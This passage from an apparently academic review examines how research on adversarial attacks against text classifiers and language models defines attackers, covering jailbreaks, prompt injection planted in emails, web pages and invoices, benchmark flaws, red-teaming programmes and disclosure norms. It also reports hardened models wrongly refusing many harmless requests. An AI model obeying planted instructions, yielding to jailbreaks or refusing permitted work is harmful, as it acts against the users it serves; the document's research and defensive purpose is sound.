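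| Model | No hardening | Altered vectors | Reworded text | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 |

The vector training protected against some text attacks. On the largest model, an attack that appends a computed string of characters succeeded 70.0% of the time before the training and 12.5% after it. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language still succeeded 65.0% of the time, down from 97.5%. Testing only the computed string would therefore overstate how well vector training defends against someone who can rephrase a request.

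Training only on realistic rewordings wasn't enough either, as it left all four models open to at least one attack on 70% or more of the requests. The combined training worked far better, but the models also refused more harmless requests. On a test of 250 harmless requests designed to catch excessive refusals, Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% before the combined training and 40.0% after it.

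## Whether research on chatbots and AI agents repeats the pattern

Most of the attacks described so far were on classifiers, which only label text. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly attacked large language models, which write answers. These models can also act if a developer connects them to email, files or a browser, and are then called *agents*. Researchers from both fields now attack many of the same models, so the gap that Chen and colleagues described in 2022 may have closed.

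### The user as attacker and the user as victim

In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer wants it to refuse, such as help with a crime. In a *prompt injection*, somebody else plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the user's agent reads them during an ordinary task. The watch seller could jailbreak a chatbot so that it writes fraudulent advertisements, or could send people an email that tells their AI assistants to recommend the watches. The two attacks succeed under different conditions:

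$$\text{jailbreak:} \quad g(p) \in H$$

$$\text{prompt injection:} \quad g(u, c) = a, \qquad a \notin A(u)$$

Here $g$ is what the system writes or does. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole prompt $p$ and wants an output in $H$, the set of harmful outputs. In a prompt injection, an innocent user writes the request $u$ and the attacker writes part of the content $c$. The attacker wants the agent to take an action $a$ that is outside $A(u)$, the set of actions the user authorised.

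Neither condition compares the attacker's text with an original, so the imperceptibility constraint no longer applies in its old form. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why jailbreaks have no equivalent in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. A classifier should give different answers for a cat and a dog, so altering a cat picture to change the classifier's answer means little unless the picture still shows a cat. Researchers therefore limit how much the picture can change. But a chatbot should never give out instructions for a bomb, whatever the user types, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt.

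The user also has nobody to hide the prompt from, so a jailbreak prompt can be complete nonsense as long as the answer is useful to them.

Hiding the planted text can still matter in a prompt injection, because the user may look at the email or web page that contains it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the user's screen shows the planted text from whether a person who saw it would understand it. The old constraint combined the two. The paper classifies six public demonstrations of attacks on real products such as GitHub and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and in five of them the planted text was visible.

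*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 attack papers and counted 27 with "invisible" instructions. Of those 27, 11 used strings that a reader could see but not understand, and another 10 buried the instructions in a large amount of other material. Many of these would probably count as visible under the definition that Chang and colleagues use, so the two counts conflict less than they appear to.

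The table compares both attacks with the older case of a person posting abuse.

| | Evading a hate-speech filter | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The person posting | The user | A third party |
| Who may suffer | People who read the post | Anyone the user harms with the answer | Usually the user |
| What the attacker needs | A post that is still abusive | A useful answer | An action or answer the user didn't authorise |
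| Whether people must overlook the attack | No, unless a moderator reads it | No | Sometimes |

The victim of a prompt injection is usually easy to identify, but what counts as an attack depends on the user's task. Chang and colleagues describe a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report acts without authorisation if the user asked for a summary, but follows a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Researchers therefore can't label a text as a prompt injection without specifying the user's request.

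The terms aren't settled, either. Some researchers call it *direct* prompt injection when users override an application developer's instructions. In 17 of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the attacker was such a user. The other 20 studied attacks by third parties, and the rest of this section uses "prompt injection" only for those.

### Signs that the fields have moved closer

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for NLP, has an interest group on security called SIGSEC. It was proposed in July 2023, according to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025). SIGSEC announced that it aimed, among other things, to bridge the information security and computational linguistics communities, which it said security researchers were already trying to do. Its president, Leon Derczynski, works on language-model security at NVIDIA and teaches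 NLP at a university in Copenhagen. He also co-wrote Lent and colleagues' survey of 80 NLP papers.

The group held its first workshop, LLMSEC, in Vienna in the summer of 2025. The organisers invited "war stories" as well as ordinary papers, and the war stories did not need new quantitative results. This partly addresses the complaint about novelty, because researchers could publish an account of an instructive experience without inventing a method.

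The workshop was small, though. *Special Interest Group for Security*, the group's page in the ACL's archive, lists 16 papers from 2025. SIGSEC describes the workshop as annual. In March 2026 the page listed only the first one, but a summer 2026 workshop would not have appeared yet. Lent also presented the survey at a separate workshop, *Foundations of Language Model Security*.

The evidence of convergence is stronger for what researchers study. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of the four main security conferences and four software engineering conferences. It found 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the work, 38 of them about the security or safety of the models themselves. Only a handful of the 88 security papers in the earlier review were about fooling models that process text.

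Attackers in prompt-injection papers have also become more plausible. Wang and colleagues report a shift from white-box attacks on bare models to black-box attacks on agents, and 28 of the 37 papers they examined assume black-box access. *LongPIBench* (2026) rejects arbitrary goals, such as making a model print "compromised", and gives its attackers something to gain. One is a job applicant who wants to be shortlisted, and another is a programmer who wants a questionable code change approved. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects that some earlier work let attackers change anything in the agent's surroundings, and limits its own attackers to places they could realistically reach. Chen and colleagues made much the same criticism of word-substitution attacks.

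Companies have moved in the same direction. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own products to find faults. By October 2024, the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. For each operation, it records the system, the *actor* it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The team recommends starting from the impact and working backwards to how someone could cause it, because this is more likely to find problems that matter outside the laboratory.

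The actor in the Microsoft team's framework doesn't have to be malicious. Two of the team's five published case studies have no attacker. One involves a distressed person talking to a chatbot, and the other involves an ordinary user whose requests for pictures of bosses and secretaries could reveal gender bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone works to obtain it. Chen and colleagues wanted papers to separate security from evaluation, and the Microsoft team does this within a single framework by naming the actor in each case.

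A division between AI safety and cybersecurity researchers may be replacing the one between NLP and security researchers. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), the two fields developed separately and use the terms "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Jailbreaks don't clearly belong to either field, since a safety researcher may focus on the model's bad behavior while a security researcher looks for an attacker.

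### Harmful requests that nobody may need

Researchers usually test jailbreaks on a fixed list of requests that a model should refuse. One list, JailbreakBench, has 100 requests. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) reports that JailbreakBench's creators drew on earlier work and sorted the requests into categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. HarmBench has 510 forbidden behaviours. A third list, AdvBench (2023), is unrelated to the Advbench that Chen and colleagues assembled in 2022.

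A usage policy lists what a company doesn't want its model to do, which is different from what criminals want it to do. Some forbidden answers would not help a criminal, and others are easy to find elsewhere. This resembles the older problem with film reviews but is less severe, because somebody might really want help with a crime.

These studies often describe what attackers can do but not why they attack. In the survey *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the attacker wants to make a model violate its safety policies with as little effort as possible, using attacks that work across many prompts, tasks and models. Someone who wants one answer from one chatbot doesn't need such a general attack, but a researcher comparing methods does, and a criminal who sells access to a jailbroken model might. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*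 (2026) classifies 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences by features such as the attacker's access and the trust boundary the attack crosses, but not by what the attacker stands to gain.

Rando and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic and the university ETH Zurich, think the field has gone backwards in this respect. It was easy to tell whether an older attack had succeeded, because the classifier was either wrong or not. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge a chatbot's answers. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing dangerous. People without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

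*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a small study of three models and 50 prompts, acknowledges the same limit. Its scores measure whether an answer met a set criterion, not whether the answer could help anyone do harm. An expert's opinion on whether the answer is correct and useful would be the equivalent of the validity ratings that Chen and colleagues collected. Microsoft's team has specialists judge answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, because it finds language models unreliable as judges there.

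Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that the messiness is a sign of progress, because researchers have moved from toy problems to unrestricted attackers. Another is that jailbreaks are easier to define than adversarial examples, since a model simply has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into individually harmless questions, which makes it very hard to check whether a model meets that requirement.

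The first of these objections has some merit, because jailbreak research has dropped the imperceptibility constraint that Chen and colleagues criticised. White-box access is also realistic for models whose parameters anyone can download. But removing restrictions on an attacker doesn't necessarily make the attacker realistic. Rando and colleagues accept work on poorly defined problems when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific work, they prefer smaller problems with exact definitions, and they want researchers to state which purpose a paper serves.

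A benchmark can specify what its attacker can do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes a user who sends one prompt, sees the reply and has no other access. It measures a jailbreak's effect by comparing replies to the same harmful request with and without it. Limiting the attacker to one prompt makes the test easy to repeat, but people tend to try again after a filter blocks them, as the Roblox users did.

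### What nine hundred papers study

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides the largest count. The team used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers dated 2023 to 2026. Of the 863 papers that mentioned an attack on a model in use, 712 mentioned jailbreaks and 192 mentioned prompt injection, with some mentioning both.

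Attacks that take over a system or its tools make up a growing share of those studied in research on chatbots and AI agents. Iyer and colleagues merged different names for the same attack and sorted the resulting 2,521 attacks by their target. Attacks that bypass a model's safety training fell from 92% of the total in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that take over a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. In a check of 200 classifications, people agreed with 92%, so labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the trend. However, the papers came from a database that doesn't publish its inclusion criteria, and Iyer and colleagues didn't separate NLP papers from security papers.

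They also found that only about 18% of the attacks reported since 2024 add something new to their classification, and that one well-known attack appears under 29 different names. Much of the newer work may recombine existing parts, as many word-substitution attacks did. But researchers can have good reasons to vary an old attack, such as checking whether a defence still works.

None of these surveys can show whether the gap between the fields has closed. Wang and colleagues excluded jailbreaks, and Evertz and colleagues left out NLP conferences. Nobody has compared jailbreak papers from NLP and security conferences and asked who would gain from each attack.

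### Success rates and the systems behind them

Evertz and colleagues looked for flaws in the papers' methods and did not categorize threat models. Fifteen researchers, two per paper, checked the 72 papers for nine common problems, such as test data that a model may have seen in training. Every paper had at least one problem, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. The most common was a failure to identify the exact version of the model, which affected 53 papers fully and another nine partly. In nearly half of the papers, researchers applied their findings to models they hadn't tested.

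These problems affect what we can infer about an attacker from a success rate. When Evertz and colleagues tried the same mix of attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.6% succeeded against one version and 16.1% against the other. In a separate test, one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of hateful tweets and another caught 41%. A person posting abuse would face much stronger detection on a site that used the first version, although both are called GPT-4.

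*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), a review of 272 studies, adds that an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. If an attacker disguises a request, a weak model may not understand it well enough to give a harmful answer. The low success rate then makes the model look safe when it is only less capable.

In prompt injection, the attacker's goal can affect whether an attack succeeds. Chang and colleagues ran 40 test cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, on a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then wrote a variant of each case. Among other changes, the planted text now concerned the user's own task and was meant to falsify information instead of triggering an extra action. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to report a total of 50 dollars instead of 500. Seven of the 40 variants succeeded.

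A difference between none and seven is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also tested four added defences. Between one and eight variants succeeded against each, but 40 cases are too few to rank defences with similar results. The agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks under the defence with the fewest successful attacks, but 90% under another that stopped all but three attacks.

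Chang and colleagues argue that a benchmark's size is a poor guide to how many kinds of attacker it covers. One collection contains 208,095 attacks from a public competition, but they cover only four scenarios. AgentDojo doesn't specify whether the agent's owner trusts the source of the planted text, so nobody can tell from its results whether a defence would stop a dishonest colleague as well as a stranger. Chang and colleagues want anyone who publishes a defence to list the kinds of attack it covers, instead of claiming protection against prompt injection in general.

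### Who uses jailbreaks and plants instructions

Some jailbreak attackers do have a clear motive. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a study of underground markets that found 212 malicious services built on language models. Some sellers used jailbreak prompts on commercial models, and others used models without safeguards. The second group matters for judging threat models because a criminal who can use an unrestricted model has reason to jailbreak a protected one only if it does the job better or costs less.

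Simple methods also seem to dominate attacks on chatbots and AI agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums much more widely than computed ones, despite the attention researchers give to the latter. Their explanation is that most models are easy to jailbreak, so attackers have little reason to use anything complicated. Their own operations show what works for a professional team with permission to attack, but they aren't direct evidence of what criminals do.

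The record for prompt injection is much larger. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of planted instructions, added results from two other search services, and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. About eight pages in a million in the main web collection contained such instructions. The table shows what the instructions appeared to be for, and some of them had more than one aim.

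| Apparent aim | Instances | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secret information | 13 | 10 |

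Website operators had planted 78% of the instructions themselves, and the most common targets were programs that collect web content for AI systems. Many of these operators would probably see themselves as the victims and the AI company as the intruder. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, which fits messages meant only for machines.

Most of the instructions would also have failed. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, no model obeyed more than 8% of the time when it received a page as plain text, and smaller models had the highest rates. When the models could see the structure of the page, they obeyed between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time.

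Research papers assume a more dangerous attacker than most of those who plant instructions on web pages. Four of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed were about stealing information, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the instructions found on the web. This difference doesn't make the papers unrealistic, because a single theft of company data could do more harm than thousands of pages with instructions for a crawler to produce nonsense. The search for these instructions also relied on known phrases, so it would have missed a carefully worded attack. It covered public web pages but not private email, where someone after a particular company's secrets would have more reason to plant an attack.

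## Proposals for stating the goal of an attack paper

In their 2022 critique, Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state the goal of an attack, such as revealing a security concern or evaluating robustness, and to develop the attack under a problem definition that fits that goal. They value both kinds of work and only want more accurate claims. They don't specify where the statement should go, how detailed it should be or who should check it, so an author could comply in a sentence or two.

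They similarly ask researchers to study defences that help a model cope with unusual but honest text separately from defences that resist malicious users. Other proposals would require authors to write much more.

### How much freedom the attacker has

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already criticised research on defences, mostly for image classifiers. The co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had helped make small perturbations the standard problem. They found well over fifty papers that used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by a limited amount. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no real system whose attackers would have to follow such rules. A common example was a stop sign subtly altered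 to confuse self-driving cars, but they pointed out that it would be much easier to knock the sign over.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) proposes that authors explain their motivation and describe what the attacker may do. It divides attacker freedom into five classes based on whether the attacker chooses the starting input and what the finished input has to achieve.

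| Class | Starting input | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Fixed in advance | People can't tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Fixed in advance | The content survives, however visible the change | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The input looks genuine to people | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards are watching |
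| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The input carries a certain kind of content, or still works | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

Spam is content-constrained because a spammer selling watches can send any email that advertises them and doesn't need to preserve a particular one. Gilmer and colleagues put people who want to get any objectionable picture or video onto a social media site in the same class, and someone who wants to post abuse of any kind belongs there too. But a person who wants to spread a specific lie about a specific neighbour has much less choice, so that attack is closer to a content-preserving change.

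This difference affects how hard the attack is. Suppose a filter misses 5% of abusive comments even when nobody disguises them. If the misses are independent, someone who writes $k$ different comments gets at least one through with probability

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 64% for 20 comments. Gilmer and colleagues call this a *test set attack*, because the attacker changes nothing and relies on the model's ordinary errors. Every defence they surveyed was open to it, and some made it easier by raising the error rate on unaltered inputs. The experiments on Advbench, Chen and colleagues' collection of security datasets, altered existing texts. They therefore gave spammers and abusive posters less freedom than these people often have, and the success rates may understate what someone could do by starting afresh.

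Sentiment analysis has no obvious place in the table, because the classes describe an attacker and it's hard to say who would attack a classifier of film reviews. Word substitution isn't an indistinguishable change, because the new words are visible. Sentiment could matter to an attacker in another application, such as a program that trades shares based on the mood of social media posts. Misleading posts would be non-suspicious inputs if other people also had to believe them.

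Gilmer and colleagues want security papers to name at least one real system that motivates the rules, and preferably to secure one. Authors should state whether the defender can respond to a known attack or must anticipate every possible one. They should explain why users would accept a defence that causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers who can't find a suitable system can still study small changes, but should give another reason for doing so, probably one unrelated to security.

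Gilmer and colleagues' model of good practice is a paper by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley on spam filtering. Spammers were already deliberately misspelling words associated with spam, and the three researchers built a filter that resisted this trick. The filter could still fail in the worst case, but Gilmer and colleagues thought the work made practical sense because the trick was common at the time.

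### Harm and disclosure

Lent and colleagues are more concerned with who the research might hurt. Of the 80 papers they surveyed, only 37% mentioned misuse, the most commonly mentioned harm. They recommend that researchers weigh the harm of doing a study against the harm of not doing it, design the experiments to reduce harm, and explain these decisions in the main text.

They praise one group for planting fake secrets in a model's training data, so that an attack on private data could not expose a real person's. They also praise researchers who avoided real-world systems to keep users from harm. This advice partly conflicts with that of Gilmer and colleagues, who want work on real systems. The team that attacked Gmail resolved this by getting permission first, which most academics would struggle to do.

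Lent and colleagues suggest that researchers contact the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and report in the paper that they did so. They also say researchers should release code when that would help defenders. If releasing it would be too dangerous, researchers should, in their view, explain why and reconsider whether to publish the attack at all.

Lent and colleagues also explain that this is harder for models than for ordinary software, because a company may have to retrain a model at great expense to remove a flaw. Their example is LAION-5B, a large collection of images and captions that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline. Companies that had already trained models on it still had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk, but the warning allowed them to make that choice knowingly.

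Openly available models may no longer have a maintainer. Lent and colleagues still recommend trying to report flaws, by posting a report on the site that hosts the model or emailing its creators, but they offer no real solution for researchers who test dozens of models. Disclosure can work for commercial models. As an example, they cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and others, who reported a flaw to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

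Finally, Lent and colleagues want researchers to test more languages. English appeared in 97% of the papers they surveyed, and only one paper studied a language with very little data, Tibetan. Attackers can use such languages to get around a chatbot's safety training, so a weakness in one language can put speakers of every other language at risk. Lent and colleagues also want researchers to seek consent from the communities whose languages they test, although they recognise that waiting for consent can leave those communities exposed for longer.

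An author who followed all this advice would report whom they had warned and when, why they had released or withheld the code, and which languages they had tested, but wouldn't have to describe a plausible attacker. To write a warning, though, they would have to work out whose product is at risk, and they might find nobody to warn about an attack on film reviews.

### One attack with two goals

Suppose a researcher has built an attack that replaces words in a text with alternatives from a language model until a classifier changes its answer. A goal statement for a security paper could read:

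> The purpose is to find out whether someone can post abuse that a site's filter would normally block. The attacker has an ordinary account and can run a language model. The site publishes or rejects each comment without showing a score, and it suspends the account after ten rejections. The attacker may change a comment in any way that leaves the abuse clear to other users.

For a robustness paper, the same researcher could write:

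> The purpose is to find out whether a classifier of film reviews gives the same answer when people express the same opinion in different words. There is no attacker. The search uses the classifier's parameters and replaces at most one word in ten. A replacement counts only if readers agree that it preserves the sentence's meaning.

The two statements lead to different experiments.

| Choice | Security | Robustness |
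|---|---|---|
| Task | Abusive comments that the filter blocks | Film reviews that the classifier labels correctly |
| Access | Publish-or-reject decisions | Parameters and gradients |
| Limits on edits | The abuse stays clear | The meaning stays the same, and at most 10% of the words change |
| Simpler method for comparison | Misspelling words by hand | Random synonyms in the same positions |
| Main measure | Comments that get through before the tenth rejection and are still abusive | Reviews that the classifier gets right in every valid version |
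| Permitted conclusion | Someone with these means can beat this filter at least this often | The classifier depends on the choice of words in at least this share of reviews |
| Unsupported conclusion | People who post abuse use this method | Someone could profit from the errors |

The researcher can't use the same program for both the robustness test and the security test. If the original attack relied on confidence scores, the security version needs a new search method or a substitute filter to practice on. The two tests also need different comparison methods. The security test compares the attack with misspelling, because a person posting abuse has no reason to use the new attack if misspelling works just as well. For robustness, the comparison is with random synonyms, since the search has added nothing if they do as much damage.

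With $N$ texts in each experiment, the main measures are

$$\text{security:} \quad S = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\text{comments that get through in time and are still abusive}\}$$

$$\text{robustness:} \quad R = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\text{reviews labelled correctly in every valid version}\}$$

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 abusive comments. The filter publishes 240 of them, and readers find 90 of those still abusive, so $S$ is 9%. The attacker also loses 760 accounts, more than eight for each abusive comment that appears. Adding the price of an account and the attacker's working time would give the kind of cost that Apruzzese and colleagues want in a threat model.

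In the robustness experiment, the search changes the classifier's answer on 550 reviews, but readers reject 150 of the altered versions. That leaves 400 real failures, so $R$ is at most 60%. It could be lower, because the search may have missed some valid versions that the classifier gets wrong.

A conventional paper might have reported success rates of 24% and 55%. The site's owner could not work out from either number how much abuse gets through, nor could someone choosing a sentiment classifier work out how often a fair rewording defeats it.

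### Objections to a required statement

One experiment can sometimes serve both goals. If a person with ten attempts and no access to scores can make a classifier fail, a tester with full access can too, as long as the robustness test allows the same edit. Padding a comment with irrelevant words could get it past a filter, for example, but that wouldn't show whether the filter is robust to synonym substitution. The inference doesn't work in the other direction, because a tester with gradients may find failures that the person posting abuse could never find. Researchers can therefore report one set of runs under both goals if they count the successes separately for each.

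Claims about defences need the same care. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence of the time for a classifier of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it using the small changes it was built to resist. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, the defence failed every time. An even simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically needed about six queries to cause an error. The defence worked well against small changes but gave almost no protection against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable.

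A more practical worry is that goal statements will become boilerplate. The ACL's conferences already require authors to complete a checklist on responsible research. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the published answers for 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers in the main track to be poor or in bad faith, usually because the explanations were very short or empty. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Some who claimed to discuss risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

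Authors have an incentive to fill in such forms carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Magnusson and others of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Some authors gave the same answer to every question. The 53% is harder to interpret, because the checklist's guidance expects many papers to be foundational work with no particular application, and their authors may reasonably have no risks to report.

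The best protection against boilerplate is a statement that reviewers can compare with the experiments. They can check "The attacker sees no scores and can make ten attempts", which is wrong if the method uses scores or averages 300 queries, but "This work raises awareness of security risks" is compatible with any results. Publishing the explanations seems more useful than setting a minimum word count for them, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend, which could just as easily produce longer boilerplate. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), completed checklists now appear with accepted papers at the ACL's conferences, so any reader can check them.

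The most serious objection is that a reviewer who insisted on a real attacker might have rejected early work such as the discovery that tiny changes could fool image classifiers, which had no security purpose. Attacks can also become practical later, when prices fall or a company publishes its model's parameters. Gilmer and colleagues agree that researchers should consider hypothetical threats, although they prefer work that starts from real ones. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that research on small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and that it may matter for security later.

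Requiring a stated goal needn't exclude any of this work. An author can say that the aim is to understand a model and that no attacker is known. If the attack may become a threat, the author can name what would have to change, such as a leak of the filter's parameters or a tenfold drop in the cost of each query. The request from Chen and colleagues easily allows such a paper. The demand for a real system is riskier, because a reviewer could use it to reject speculative security research that is honest about its assumptions.

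### Later attack papers

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) cites Chen and colleagues and tests its attack on four of the five security tasks in Advbench. The attacker never queries the target and has no access to its training data. They train a substitute model on a different dataset for the same task and submit one altered text.

On the two datasets of sensitive information, this single attempt succeeded 54.6% and 43.3% of the time. The five older attacks that Chen and colleagues had tested never exceeded 3.4% on those datasets, even with ten queries. On spam, the new method succeeded only 5.1% and 0.7% of the time, and the older attacks didn't reach even those rates.

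Na and colleagues still score their texts on similarity to the original, fluency and grammar. This may still fit the 2022 advice, because Chen and colleagues made these aims secondary but didn't say to drop them. Na and colleagues also had four people judge a sample of the texts. The judges gave the texts about 3.8 out of 5 for preserving meaning on both datasets. On one sensitive-information dataset, they assigned the correct label to 82% of the altered texts and 84% of the originals.

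The ratings don't measure whether the valuable information survives, which someone leaking company secrets would care about most. The attack keeps the first half of each text and writes a new second half, so a fact in the original second half may be lost even if the text scores high for overall meaning. A goal statement that named the leaker and the information would have made this gap obvious.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, come much closer to stating the goal of their attack. They attack systems that check claims against evidence, and describe an attacker who can make ten queries and receives only yes-or-no answers. One version of this attacker spreads a claim they know to be false and wants the system to accept it. Language models rewrote the claims and learned from each failure.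 About 20% to 40% of the claims got past three modern systems, and 97% got past an older one.

The rewritten claims also have to be grammatical and coherent. That suits this attacker, because a false claim has to persuade people after it gets past the checker. The other version of the attacker, a propagandist who rewords true claims to get them marked as false, is less convincing, because other people would normally choose the wording of the truths that a propagandist wants to suppress.

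### What the conferences require

ACL Rolling Review, the service that reviews NLP papers for the ACL's conferences, has no checklist question about a threat model or the purpose of an attack. Under limitations, it suggests that authors discuss strong assumptions and the scope of their claims, which could include an attacker's access. Under risks, it mentions adversarial attacks and suggests providing defences alongside them. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The service did not add such a question when it updated the checklist in October 2024, two years after Chen and colleagues published their request.

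ACL Rolling Review's call for papers requires a limitations section but makes an ethics section optional. It doesn't list security as a topic area, so authors have to submit an attack paper under another heading, such as machine learning or the analysis of models. The reviewers may therefore know a lot about language models but very little about attackers. The ethics process won't necessarily make up for this, since ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* treat a missing ethics section as the wrong reason to send a paper for ethics review.

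USENIX Security has a more direct rule for work on the security of machine learning, including adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection: "all papers submitted should provide a threat model". According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), the 2026 conference also required an ethics analysis based on the people the research could affect. In the call for its 2027 conference, USENIX tells researchers to address ethical issues before they begin the research, much as Lent and colleagues recommend.

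These are the rules of only one security conference, and stating a threat model doesn't make it plausible. The paper about the hospital employee, which appeared at the same conference, did specify what the attacker could do. Still, readers can dispute an assumption much more easily when it is written down. The ACL could get most of this benefit by adding one question to its checklist, on whether a paper claims to reveal a security problem and, if so, who could exploit it.
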